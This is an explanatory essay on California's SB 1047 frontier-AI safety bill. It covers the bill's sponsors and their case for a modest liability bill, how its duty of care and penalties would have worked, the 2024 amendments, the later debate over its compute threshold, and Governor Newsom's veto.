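# California's SB 1047: its sponsors and their case for a narrow AI liability bill

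## What was SB 1047, and why did its sponsors want a narrow bill?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill's definition of "critical harm" covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

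The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models" whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. It also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million, and a large amount of computing, on fine-tuning (further training) such a model. Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut down every copy under its control, and publish a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer would also have had to test the model before release, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue over violations. The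 bill would also have barred retaliation against employees who warned the state of dangers.

### The sponsors and the drafting

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that helps draft and promote it. The legislator who carries the bill is its "author". SB 1047's three sponsors joined after Wiener had published an outline.

Senator Scott Wiener took up the subject in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists were meeting at "A.I. salons" to discuss where the technology was heading. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, an acquaintance of the blog's writer explained AI risk to Wiener in his office. In September 2023 Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which legislators use to draw comments before they write the full text. It could not move through the normal process that late in the year. His office's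 announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described a plan under which developers of the most advanced models would disclose which risks they tested for and how they would respond to warning signs. A reviewing body would assess those disclosures. The plan also called for "strong liability" for foreseeable harm, a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing to train a frontier model, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers.

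Wiener then looked for organisations that could turn this into a statute. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at one of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the three groups put "additional technical meat on the bones", while Wiener stayed close to the details. The Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that had organised the 2023 open letter in which hundreds of researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Astral Codex Ten speculates that the nonprofit provided some of the technical expertise the bill needed.

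Encode Justice, now called Encode, brought a youth movement to the campaign. Teenagers had founded it, and by Astral Codex Ten's account it had grown to about a thousand young people in four years. Its president, Sneha Revanur, welcomed the bill's "youth input" when Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the bill in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Late in the campaign, Encode also recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

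Economic Security California Action came from a different tradition, progressive economic policy, and was worried about market power. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, quotes the group's argument that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could favour some customers over others. The group therefore backed CalCompute and a rule requiring cloud companies and model developers to publish uniform prices. Astral Codex Ten describes the bill as a merger of two wish lists and credits the group with inventing CalCompute. That credit is doubtful, because CalCompute was already in SB 294, and Wiener's office said at the time that it built on a Stanford proposal for a National Research Cloud. Little of the group's list survived. The final text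 had no pricing rule, and it reduced CalCompute to a consortium that would design a framework if a later budget funded it.

### Calvin's case for a modest bill

Calvin explained the sponsors' reasoning most fully in the 80,000 Hours interview with the host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded on 19 August 2024, nine days before the Assembly vote. He argued for an incremental approach of seeking what could pass now and building on it.

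Calvin started from commitments that leading developers had already made voluntarily, first to the White House and then at a summit in Seoul, to test for serious risks and take cybersecurity seriously. SB 1047 would attach legal consequences to breaking them. Calvin thought this was necessary because competition rewards whoever releases a product first, so companies can easily drop promises that slow them down. The commitments also helped him answer objections about cost, since a company could hardly call unaffordable what it said it was already doing. He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or less than $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. He based this estimate on conversations with people who knew the work and cited no published study for it.

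Calvin called the bill "remarkably modest and deferential to companies". He acknowledged that many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures that it lacked, such as a licensing regime, strict liability (responsibility for harm even if the developer had been careful) and testing by the government itself. His reasons for accepting a narrower bill were partly political. When Rodriguez asked whether cheaper training methods might soon make the bill's threshold obsolete, Calvin took this as a question about why the bill was not stronger, and doubted that a stronger one could pass, given the controversy over this one. He also made a practical argument that a state law can influence a company that spends $100 million on a model, but if someone could build a dangerous model for $10,000, it would spread regardless of California's liability rules. He conceded that some dangerous models would fall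 below the threshold.

The case for liability started from uncertainty about whether or when the feared harms would appear. A developer whose models caused no harm would pay no damages, so on this view even someone who thought catastrophe unlikely could support the bill. Rodriguez objected that the bill would cost something either way, and she was right, because developers would have had to test, hire auditors and file reports from the first covered model, however safe it proved. Calvin replied that these costs were small beside the cost of training, and likened them to insuring a house that probably won't burn down. So the claim that the bill would cost little if the risks weren't real depends on his cost estimate as well as on the liability rule.

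Calvin also argued that a government which waited for unmistakable danger would act too late, because computing budgets were growing so fast and SB 1047 had already taken most of a year to move through the legislature. He warned the companies that a law written after a catastrophe would probably be "a lot less nuanced and deferential" than this one, and he thought they were misjudging their own long-term interest by fighting a mild bill. His forecast of a harsher law is plausible, though he offered no precedent for it.

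Rodriguez suggested that an incremental approach might use up limited political will on a bill that would look badly designed within a year. Calvin said he was uncertain, but that he thought of political support as "a muscle that you build". The campaign had brought in allies the sponsors had not counted on, including the service workers' union SEIU, and those allies would still be there for the next attempt. Calvin gave the example of another Wiener bill, which removed a requirement that prosecutors in car break-in cases show the door had been locked. That is hard to show once a thief has smashed the window. He recalled that Wiener introduced the bill at least three times before it passed in 2024. If such a simple fix took several attempts, a first law on frontier AI could be expected to as well.

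He admitted that the opponents had been building muscle as well. That weakens the analogy, because if both sides grow stronger with each round, later rounds need not be easier to win. The prediction that the coalition would last did hold up. Economic Security California Action and Encode returned in 2025 to sponsor a successor bill, SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models*.

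Calvin said that a federal law "would be much better" than a state one, and that Congress could override SB 1047 by passing one. He did not expect it to, because Congress had been promising a data privacy law for years without passing it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered similar risks, but a later president or a court could undo it, and it contained no liability rule, compulsory audits or whistleblower protection. California had leverage of its own because the bill applied to any company doing business there, wherever it was based. Calvin cited Proposition 12, a ballot measure that bars the sale in California of pork from pigs kept in inhumane cages, including pigs raised in other states. The pork industry sued, and the Supreme Court let the measure stand.

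### The "bare minimum" letter and Lessig's article

Several prominent academics made the same case publicly. On 7 August 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, told Newsom and the leaders of both houses that SB 1047 was "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They remarked that systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard. Their list of what the bill left out overlaps with Calvin's. The bill had no licensing and no strict liability, developers needed no government agency's permission to train or release a model, and companies assessed their own risks.

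In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had already described the bill's risk assessments as "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" and its requirements as "not onerous". Both statements referred to stronger versions of the bill than the one that passed. The professors warned that removing the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake", and about a week later Wiener accepted amendments that removed a planned state regulator and softened the legal standard. The professors still supported the amended bill, and Bengio (2024), replying to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in *Fortune*, called it a "light touch and measured first step".

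Lessig (2024) argued on 30 August, in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, that SB 1047 was modest because it was "a protocol bill". It required a handful of companies to adopt safety procedures and let them decide what those procedures should be. The companies said they already had such procedures. Lessig thought they disliked the bill because auditors and whistleblowers would make it possible to find out whether they followed their procedures.

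Much of the article answers members of Congress who had written to Wiener to complain that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Lessig replied that this was like rejecting a wildfire bill because it did nothing about floods, and that the bill addressed harms such as a $500 million cyberattack, well short of the end of humanity. Garrison Lovely (2024) reported in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that two of the sponsors, Revanur and Teri Olle (the director of Economic Security California), also said they were far more focused on catastrophe than on extinction. The Center for AI Safety had spoken more openly about extinction in the spring, when it quoted the 2023 letter on the subject in its statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

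### Whether the bill was modest

Wiener had not always presented it that way. The announcement of SB 294 referred to "sweeping safety rules", and early in 2024 he told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that SB 1047 was the most ambitious proposal in the country. To NPR (2024) he described "a really light touch, basic safety approach", and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office on the day of the vote, again used the words "light touch". Amendments account for some of the change, but the two descriptions are also compatible, because even undemanding rules would be a large step in a country with no binding rules on frontier models. Calvin made the same point when he called the bill modest and, in the same answer, compared its importance to that of the European Union's AI Act.

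Opponents focused mainly on the size of that step. In April a coalition of trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date" in voluntary commitments, federal guidance or any other country's laws. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues said the rules in Europe and China were stricter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether SB 1047 would end California's technology industry. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership.

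Some of the opposition had little to do with how heavy the bill's duties were. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but still called it "fundamentally flawed" because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Someone who holds that view has no reason to prefer a mild rule on development to a strict one, since even a mild rule accepts that development should be regulated. The incrementalists mainly offered concessions on detail, which could not win such a person's support.

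Calvin thought fear of precedent drove much of the resistance. He believed many opponents saw the bill as "the first step to shutting down AI development", or expected other states to copy it, and wanted to stop all regulation of models before it started. He answered that the bill shut nothing down, since a developer who tested a model and found no serious danger could release it. He added that the public would not tolerate a permanent refusal to regulate. Astral Codex Ten reports some evidence for this, a poll in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent, with wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on. But Calvin did not say the bill would be the last of its kind, and he could not have said so credibly when Bengio, Lessig and the professors' letter all called it a first step. The opponents were right to expect further demands, but nothing in the bill provided for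 a halt to AI development.

Other objections rested on misreadings of the text. Two days before the veto, Brookings published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which examined four of them. Critics said developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause catastrophe, but the version they criticized required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. They said founders could go to prison for honest mistakes, but perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. They also said the bill would burden startups and academics, almost none of whom could spend $100 million on training a model.

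The fourth claim, that a compulsory "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, had a stronger basis. Wiener had amended the bill in June to require only that developers be able to shut down copies under their own control. But one phrase in the amended text still referred to "a covered model" without that limit, and Brookings concedes that it could have confused readers such as Li, who made the claim. The August amendments corrected the wording. Brookings also concedes that a jury might well decide that a developer who released a dangerous model with open weights had failed to take reasonable care. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading ones of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. How much of a new burden this would have been depends on how far ordinary negligence law already required the same care.

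## How would the liability rule have worked, and what did the amendments change?

Under the final text, the developer of a covered model had to take reasonable care to keep it from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The duty also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and some modified ones. While such a risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance.

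The developer's safety and security protocol would have been the main evidence of whether it had met the duty. The California Legislature listed four factors for courts to consider: the quality of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer's case without guaranteeing that it won. Because courts would have compared developers' protocols, the standard would have risen as industry practice improved, but a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

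### Lawsuits, penalties and injunctions

The Attorney General would have enforced these duties. Gary Marcus pointed out in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* that the bill had no private right of action, so members of the public could not have sued under it. Employees who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for an injunction. Victims of a disaster would have relied on existing law, which the bill expressly left in place.

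From 1 January 2026, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach $500 million. For example, the theft of a model would have been enough if the developer had neglected its security. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. The bill based that cost on average cloud prices at the time of training, which prevented a company from understating it.

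The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and legal fees. The bill would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. It would also have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

A developer that skipped its audit or published no protocol, but caused no harm or imminent threat, would have faced no fine. Fortune (2024) reported penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, but in the enrolled text those figures apply to auditors and operators of large computing clusters. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury,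 so one would have been hard to get.

### How much of this was new?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that the state's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Wiener told Lawfare (2024) that developers' existing potential liability was "profoundly broader" than anything in the bill. He was right about the range of harms, since negligence law has no $500 million threshold. It is harder to say whether negligence law would hold a developer liable when a criminal had misused its model.

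In a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, compared AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, no court would blame the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, and Anthropic argued that this gives developers a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. SB 1047 would have written that duty into law. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, that on liability the bill mostly clarified what was probably true already. Even if he was right, the bill would have stopped developers from arguing in court that they owed no such duty.

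The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter who read the amended bill line by line for his *Guide to SB 1047*, thought it mainly added transparency to current law. He expected a lawsuit after a catastrophe to differ from an ordinary negligence case in two ways: the court would have the published protocol and risk assessment as evidence, and the Attorney General would have clear standing to sue.

Lessig's phrase "protocol bill" therefore describes most of the text better than "liability bill". Most of the duties concerned writing, publishing, following and auditing a protocol, and they applied whether or not anything went wrong. Liability gave companies a reason to write a good protocol. Mowshowitz joked that Meta could meet the bare definition of a protocol by promising to laugh at safety before every release, but such a document would have failed the duty of care. Anthropic's July letter proposed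 something closer to a pure liability bill. Companies would have designed and published their own protocols, and the state would have policed little beyond the companies' honesty until a catastrophe occurred.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations, and releases the weights in 2026. An outsider removes the safeguards for a few hundred dollars and has the model carry out a cyberattack on the power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

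The model is over both thresholds, and the attack is a critical harm because it hit critical infrastructure and cost more than $500 million. The Attorney General would still have had to prove that the developer broke the law. For example, the developer might have tested the model only with its safeguards on, although the bill required the testing procedure to cover later modifications. The Attorney General would then have had to connect that failure to the damage. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

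If the Attorney General won, the maximum penalty would be $20 million, about 3 percent of the damage, or $60 million if the developer had violated the law before. The claim for damages was a much larger threat because it could approach $600 million before any punitive award. The bill did not specify how damages recovered by the state would reach the victims, who could also have brought their own negligence suits.

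The definition of a derivative complicates the case because, as printed, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That left out a copy that someone altered for a few hundred dollars. This was probably a drafting error, since Mowshowitz's guide says the original developer is responsible for cheap fine-tunes. The Attorney General could have argued instead that the original model, whose weights the developer released, had materially enabled the attack.

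Now suppose the outsider spent $12 million on fine-tuning. Under the bill, responsibility moved to the fine-tuner only if the work passed $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, though supporters often mentioned only the dollar figure. Earlier in 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At those prices, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $21 million to $33 million, so a $12 million fine-tune would have fallen short and the resulting model would have remained a derivative of the original.

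With $40 million of fine-tuning, the outsider would have passed both thresholds and become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties of one. Mowshowitz's guide treats the result as the fine-tuner's responsibility from then on. But the bill had no clause releasing the first developer, so the Attorney General might still have argued that the original model had materially enabled the harm. It was also unclear whether the outsider's penalty would be 10 percent of the $40 million or of the full $240 million. Neither penalty would deter someone willing to attack a power grid. The rule mattered more for companies building products on open-weight models.

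### The amendments

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between early June and late August. The table gives the main changes.

| When | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Covered models used over 10^26 operations, or had capability similar to a 2024 model of that size | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | Weakened |
| Early June | Developers potentially answerable for any model built on theirs | Responsibility moves to anyone who fine-tunes with more than 25% of the original computing | Clarified and narrowed |
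| Early June | Shutdown duty unclear for copies held by others | Only copies under the developer's control | Clarified |
| Later in June | "Limited duty exemption" for models without hazardous capabilities | No exemption | Strengthened |
| Later in June | No compulsory outside audit | Annual audits from 2028 (2026 in the final text) | Strengthened |
| 15 August | Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Existing Government Operations Agency, overseen by a nine-member board | Weakened |
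| 15 August | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" | Weakened and clarified |
| 15 August | Penalties possible without harm | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk | Weakened |
| 15 August | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance | Slightly weakened |
| 15 August | No fixed dollar minimum for fine-tuning | $10 million minimum that no agency could change | Clarified and narrowed |
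| 15 August | Protocols and audit reports go to the regulator | Developers publish them with redactions | Strengthened |
| 15 August | Non-binding guidance for auditors | Binding rules, and penalties for false reports | Strengthened |

The first change had the largest effect on which models the bill covered. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz wrote that the word "and" made his heart sink. The original definition would have covered more models each year, as developers found ways to get the same capability from less computing. Under the new definition, the bill would have exempted increasingly large models as computing became cheaper, because $100 million would buy a larger training run. On Clark's lower estimate, $100 million already bought more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

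Mowshowitz consoled himself that a model behind the frontier would have qualified for the limited duty exemption anyway. The exemption let a developer avoid most of the duties by giving reasonable assurance that its model did not have, and would not come close to having, a hazardous capability. But the California State Assembly's privacy committee then proposed to remove it. That strengthened the bill for the models it still covered, since their developers could no longer exempt them. Together, the two June changes made the bill's duties depend on a model's cost instead of its capabilities.

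Of the August amendments, the limit on penalties weakened the bill most, because it meant a developer could neglect its duties without being fined unless harm occurred or was imminent. The change to "reasonable care" was smaller. It lowered the standard somewhat, but it also replaced a phrase that critics had misread with one that courts have long applied.

Some August changes made the bill stricter. Earlier versions had excluded harm from publicly accessible information. The new wording excluded such harm only if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information, so the exclusion would no longer cover a bioweapon that a model pieced together from obscure virology papers. The changes would also have let the public read the protocols and audit reports, which earlier versions would have sent only to the regulator.

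Calvin's overview also lists some practical changes. Developers would have had to record their specific tests before releasing a model, but would no longer have had to set them all out before training. Contractors could have used the developer's internal whistleblower process instead of setting up their own. The amendments also removed model deletion and shutdown from the list of remedies, though a court could still have ordered other relief.

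### Whose objections did they answer?

Many of the August changes came from Anthropic's July letter. The company offered to support the bill only if the legislature made all the changes it requested. It objected mainly that the state would enforce standards before any harm had occurred, in a field where nobody yet knew the best practices. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and found many ambiguities as soon as it applied the policy to a product launch.

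Wiener accepted most of Anthropic's larger requests. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty and the pricing rule, and made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care. He kept the identity checks on large cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. He did not fully adopt Anthropic's proposed fine-tuning threshold, which was the greater of $10 million and 10 percent of the original model's cost. For the model in the example above, that would have been $20 million.

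On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. The company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that poorly designed audits might neglect safety. The letter was not an endorsement, but it was a gain for the sponsors because a company that the bill would regulate now called the compliance burden feasible. When Anthropic endorsed the successor bill SB 53 in 2025, it referred to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the 2024 effort. That description is hard to reconcile with its August letter, which had praised SB 1047 for leaving the details of protocols to companies.

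OpenAI still opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on the same day as Anthropic's second letter, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Changes to penalties or fine-tuning thresholds could not resolve an objection to state regulation itself. On 30 August Lessig still counted OpenAI, Google and Meta among the opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) likewise wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the amendments provided "additional flexibility and clarity", but that they still saw substantial problems with the bill's underlying structure.

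By then, developers of open-weight models had won the narrower shutdown duty, and small fine-tuners had no duties at all. But open-weight developers would still have had to take reasonable care over what outsiders might do with a model after release, when the developers could no longer restore its safeguards or withdraw it. The rule was meant to cover this, since giving a dangerous model away does not make it safer. Lessig argued that open-source licences disclaiming liability might make sense for ordinary economic losses, but that they were no good reason to exempt anyone from the duty of care when a catastrophe was at stake. The bill might have made a developer hesitate to release the weights of a very capable model, though it did not ban doing so. No amendment could have removed that deterrent without exempting open-weight models altogether.

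Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill from the start, had hoped that Anthropic's letter would produce a workable compromise. After the amendments, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that it had not. Ball had understood Anthropic's proposal as making a developer liable if its safety plan was weaker than its competitors' plans. Because the final text made the plan only one consideration among several, he feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability", especially for open models.

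The bill would not have made developers automatically liable for a disaster, because a developer could defend itself by showing that it had been careful. Still, a jury might reject that defence after a $600 million disaster, and the bill gave careful developers no safe harbour. Ordinary negligence law carries the same risk. Ball also argued that nearly any model could be tricked into giving precise instructions for a cyberattack, but an attack would count as a critical harm only if it caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

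Ball's claim that the regulator survived "in all but name" was better supported. Calvin's own overview says that its three most important tasks, updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors, moved to the Government Operations Agency. But Ball's main objection was that lawmakers should respond to known facts, not to predictions about a new technology. He admitted that he was partly reacting to the prospect of any compromise on a bill he had always thought fundamentally flawed. Further amendments probably would not have changed his mind.

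### The threshold in 2026

Calvin admitted in 2024 that the bill was a bet that danger would come from large, expensive systems. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would not have covered those models.

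The largest Claude models may have used more. The commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with this, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. If so, Anthropic would still have needed a protocol and an auditor for those models. Its employees could also have reported dangers from the smaller ones, because the whistleblower protections extended to models below the threshold. But the rules on testing and release would not have covered much of what the company was selling. The threshold also did not depend on a company's total spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

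Anthropic changed its advice in June 2026 and now recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a threshold of 10^26 operations, used alone, can miss capable models.

SB 1047 required the Government Operations Agency to update the computing threshold, first by 1 January 2027. But the agency could not change the $100 million requirement, and the bill covered only models that met both. At Clark's 2024 prices, 10^25 operations would cost between $7 million and $11 million. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have brought in any model that cost less than $100 million to train. Mowshowitz predicted in 2024 that the agency would in practice be able to raise the threshold but not lower it.

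The definition that Wiener dropped in June 2024 included any model about as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would probably have covered the 2026 Claude models. As training became more efficient, it would also have covered cheaper models from smaller developers, whom the $100 million requirement was meant to reassure.

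## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what passed afterwards?

SB 1047 passed both houses by large majorities. Astral Codex Ten gives the final votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, though other published counts differ by a vote or two. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, shortly before his deadline.

### Polls and lobbying

Both sides claimed public support. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), from the sponsor Economic Security California Action, put support at 80 percent of voters nationally but named no poll. Opponents published their own poll, but according to Astral Codex Ten, its question was biased and emphasised bureaucracy and damage to innovation. A third poll, whose wording supporters had worked out with opponents, found 62 percent in favour of the bill and 25 percent against.

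Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster told them, so their answers depended heavily on how the question described it. That makes the jointly worded poll the most trustworthy of the three. It found strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers. But it didn't measure how much Californians cared about the bill, and a governor can veto a popular bill with little political risk if few voters will remember it.

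In August, eight House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", which the San Francisco news site Mission Local called an unusual intervention in state legislation. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also issued a statement opposing the bill. Her statement and the letter both cited Fei-Fei Li's article in *Fortune*, but neither mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's billion-dollar startup. The investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan joined the large AI companies in opposing the bill.

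Elon Musk and his company xAI supported the bill. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought Musk was the most useful endorser because it was hard to dismiss him as anti-technology or pro-regulation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also wrote to Newsom, though Alexander thought its letter was mainly a complaint about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. A later open letter from people in show business dealt more directly with catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton called the bill "a very sensible approach" and said that the risks required "legislation with real teeth".

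### The veto message

Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. Covering only the largest, he wrote, "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed such criticism while the bill could still be amended.

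Alexander was harsher. He doubted that anyone held the view Newsom expressed, since opponents had demanded that the bill leave small developers alone and supporters had agreed. He also saw no sign that Newsom planned a stricter bill.

Newsom's point about size has held up better than these replies suggest. The computing figures Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that a frontier model can fall under SB 1047's threshold. But that was a reason to ask for a different threshold before the bill passed, or to widen it later. Vetoing it left both large and small models without binding rules.

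Newsom also objected that the bill would have applied stringent standards without adequately accounting for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One of Alexander's sources read this as a proposal to regulate applications instead of models. Under that approach, a company that adapts a general model for legal work would carry most of the responsibility for its safety. Alexander replied that a terrorist group adapting a model to help it build weapons would be unlikely to comply with California's rules. This is a good answer for deliberate misuse. As for ordinary mistakes in legal software, SB 1047 would not have made the original developer answer for them, because its duty of care concerned only critical harm.

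Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to craft it. That reply is weak because experts' agreement doesn't supply the evidence, even though they can be right about a danger before there is much evidence of it. Nathan Calvin gave a better answer when he said that catastrophic threats might appear quickly, which made the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Newsom accepted that the risks were real, but he and the sponsors disagreed about how much a state should do before the harm occurs.

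### Other explanations for the veto

Many supporters thought Newsom's veto message hid his real reasons. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Alexander pointed to Conway, who had given $200,000 to the campaign against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had helped organise technology leaders to oppose it. He assumed something similar was true of Hoffman and Tan.

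Alexander also repeated speculation that Pelosi wanted to hold back Wiener, a possible successor to her seat in Congress. Wiener ran for the seat in 2026, but this is weak evidence of why Pelosi opposed the bill in 2024. The argument about Conway is stronger because it rests on a known political debt, but it shows only that he had access and influence. Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. Newsom may have listened to his donors because he already agreed with them.

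The veto provided a rough test of opponents' argument that SB 1047 threatened to devastate the AI industry. If they were right, shares in AI companies should have risen after the veto. Alexander found that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law the day before, so the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of the damage investors expected from the bill. For comparison, Uber's shares rose 35 percent when California's voters relaxed the state's rules on gig workers.

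This is good evidence that the bill would not have devastated those four companies, but it can't rule out a smaller cost. If investors had expected the bill to reduce the companies' value by 1 percent, the veto would have raised their shares by about a third of a percent, too little to distinguish from normal daily trading. Startups have no share price to check, though Alexander argued that serious harm to them would have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips.

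### What to do next

After the veto, some supporters said SB 1047 had been a mild bill by people who liked Silicon Valley, and warned that the next one would come from people who did not. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether those worried about extinction should now join a "popular front" for an omnibus bill. It would combine SB 1047 with rules addressing disinformation and the concerns of unions and actors.

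Dean Ball thought this might work but hoped they would not try it. He thought it would make AI safety one more left-wing cause, allied with people who disliked technology in general. He proposed taking up the bill's parts separately, including audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. He expected a serious effort on any one of them to produce something sensible.

Alexander was unconvinced. Wiener had already weakened the bill considerably, and the large companies had ignored the concessions and kept predicting ruin. Alexander asked whether weakening it slightly more would win over any opponents, and thought Ball had to show that it would. He borrowed a socialist slogan, "That already was the compromise". Sympathetic articles in the left-wing magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had surprised him, although he conceded that the *Jacobin* writer, Garrison Lovely, was already an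 effective altruist. He advised seeing what Ball's side and the socialists each had to offer, and taking the better deal.

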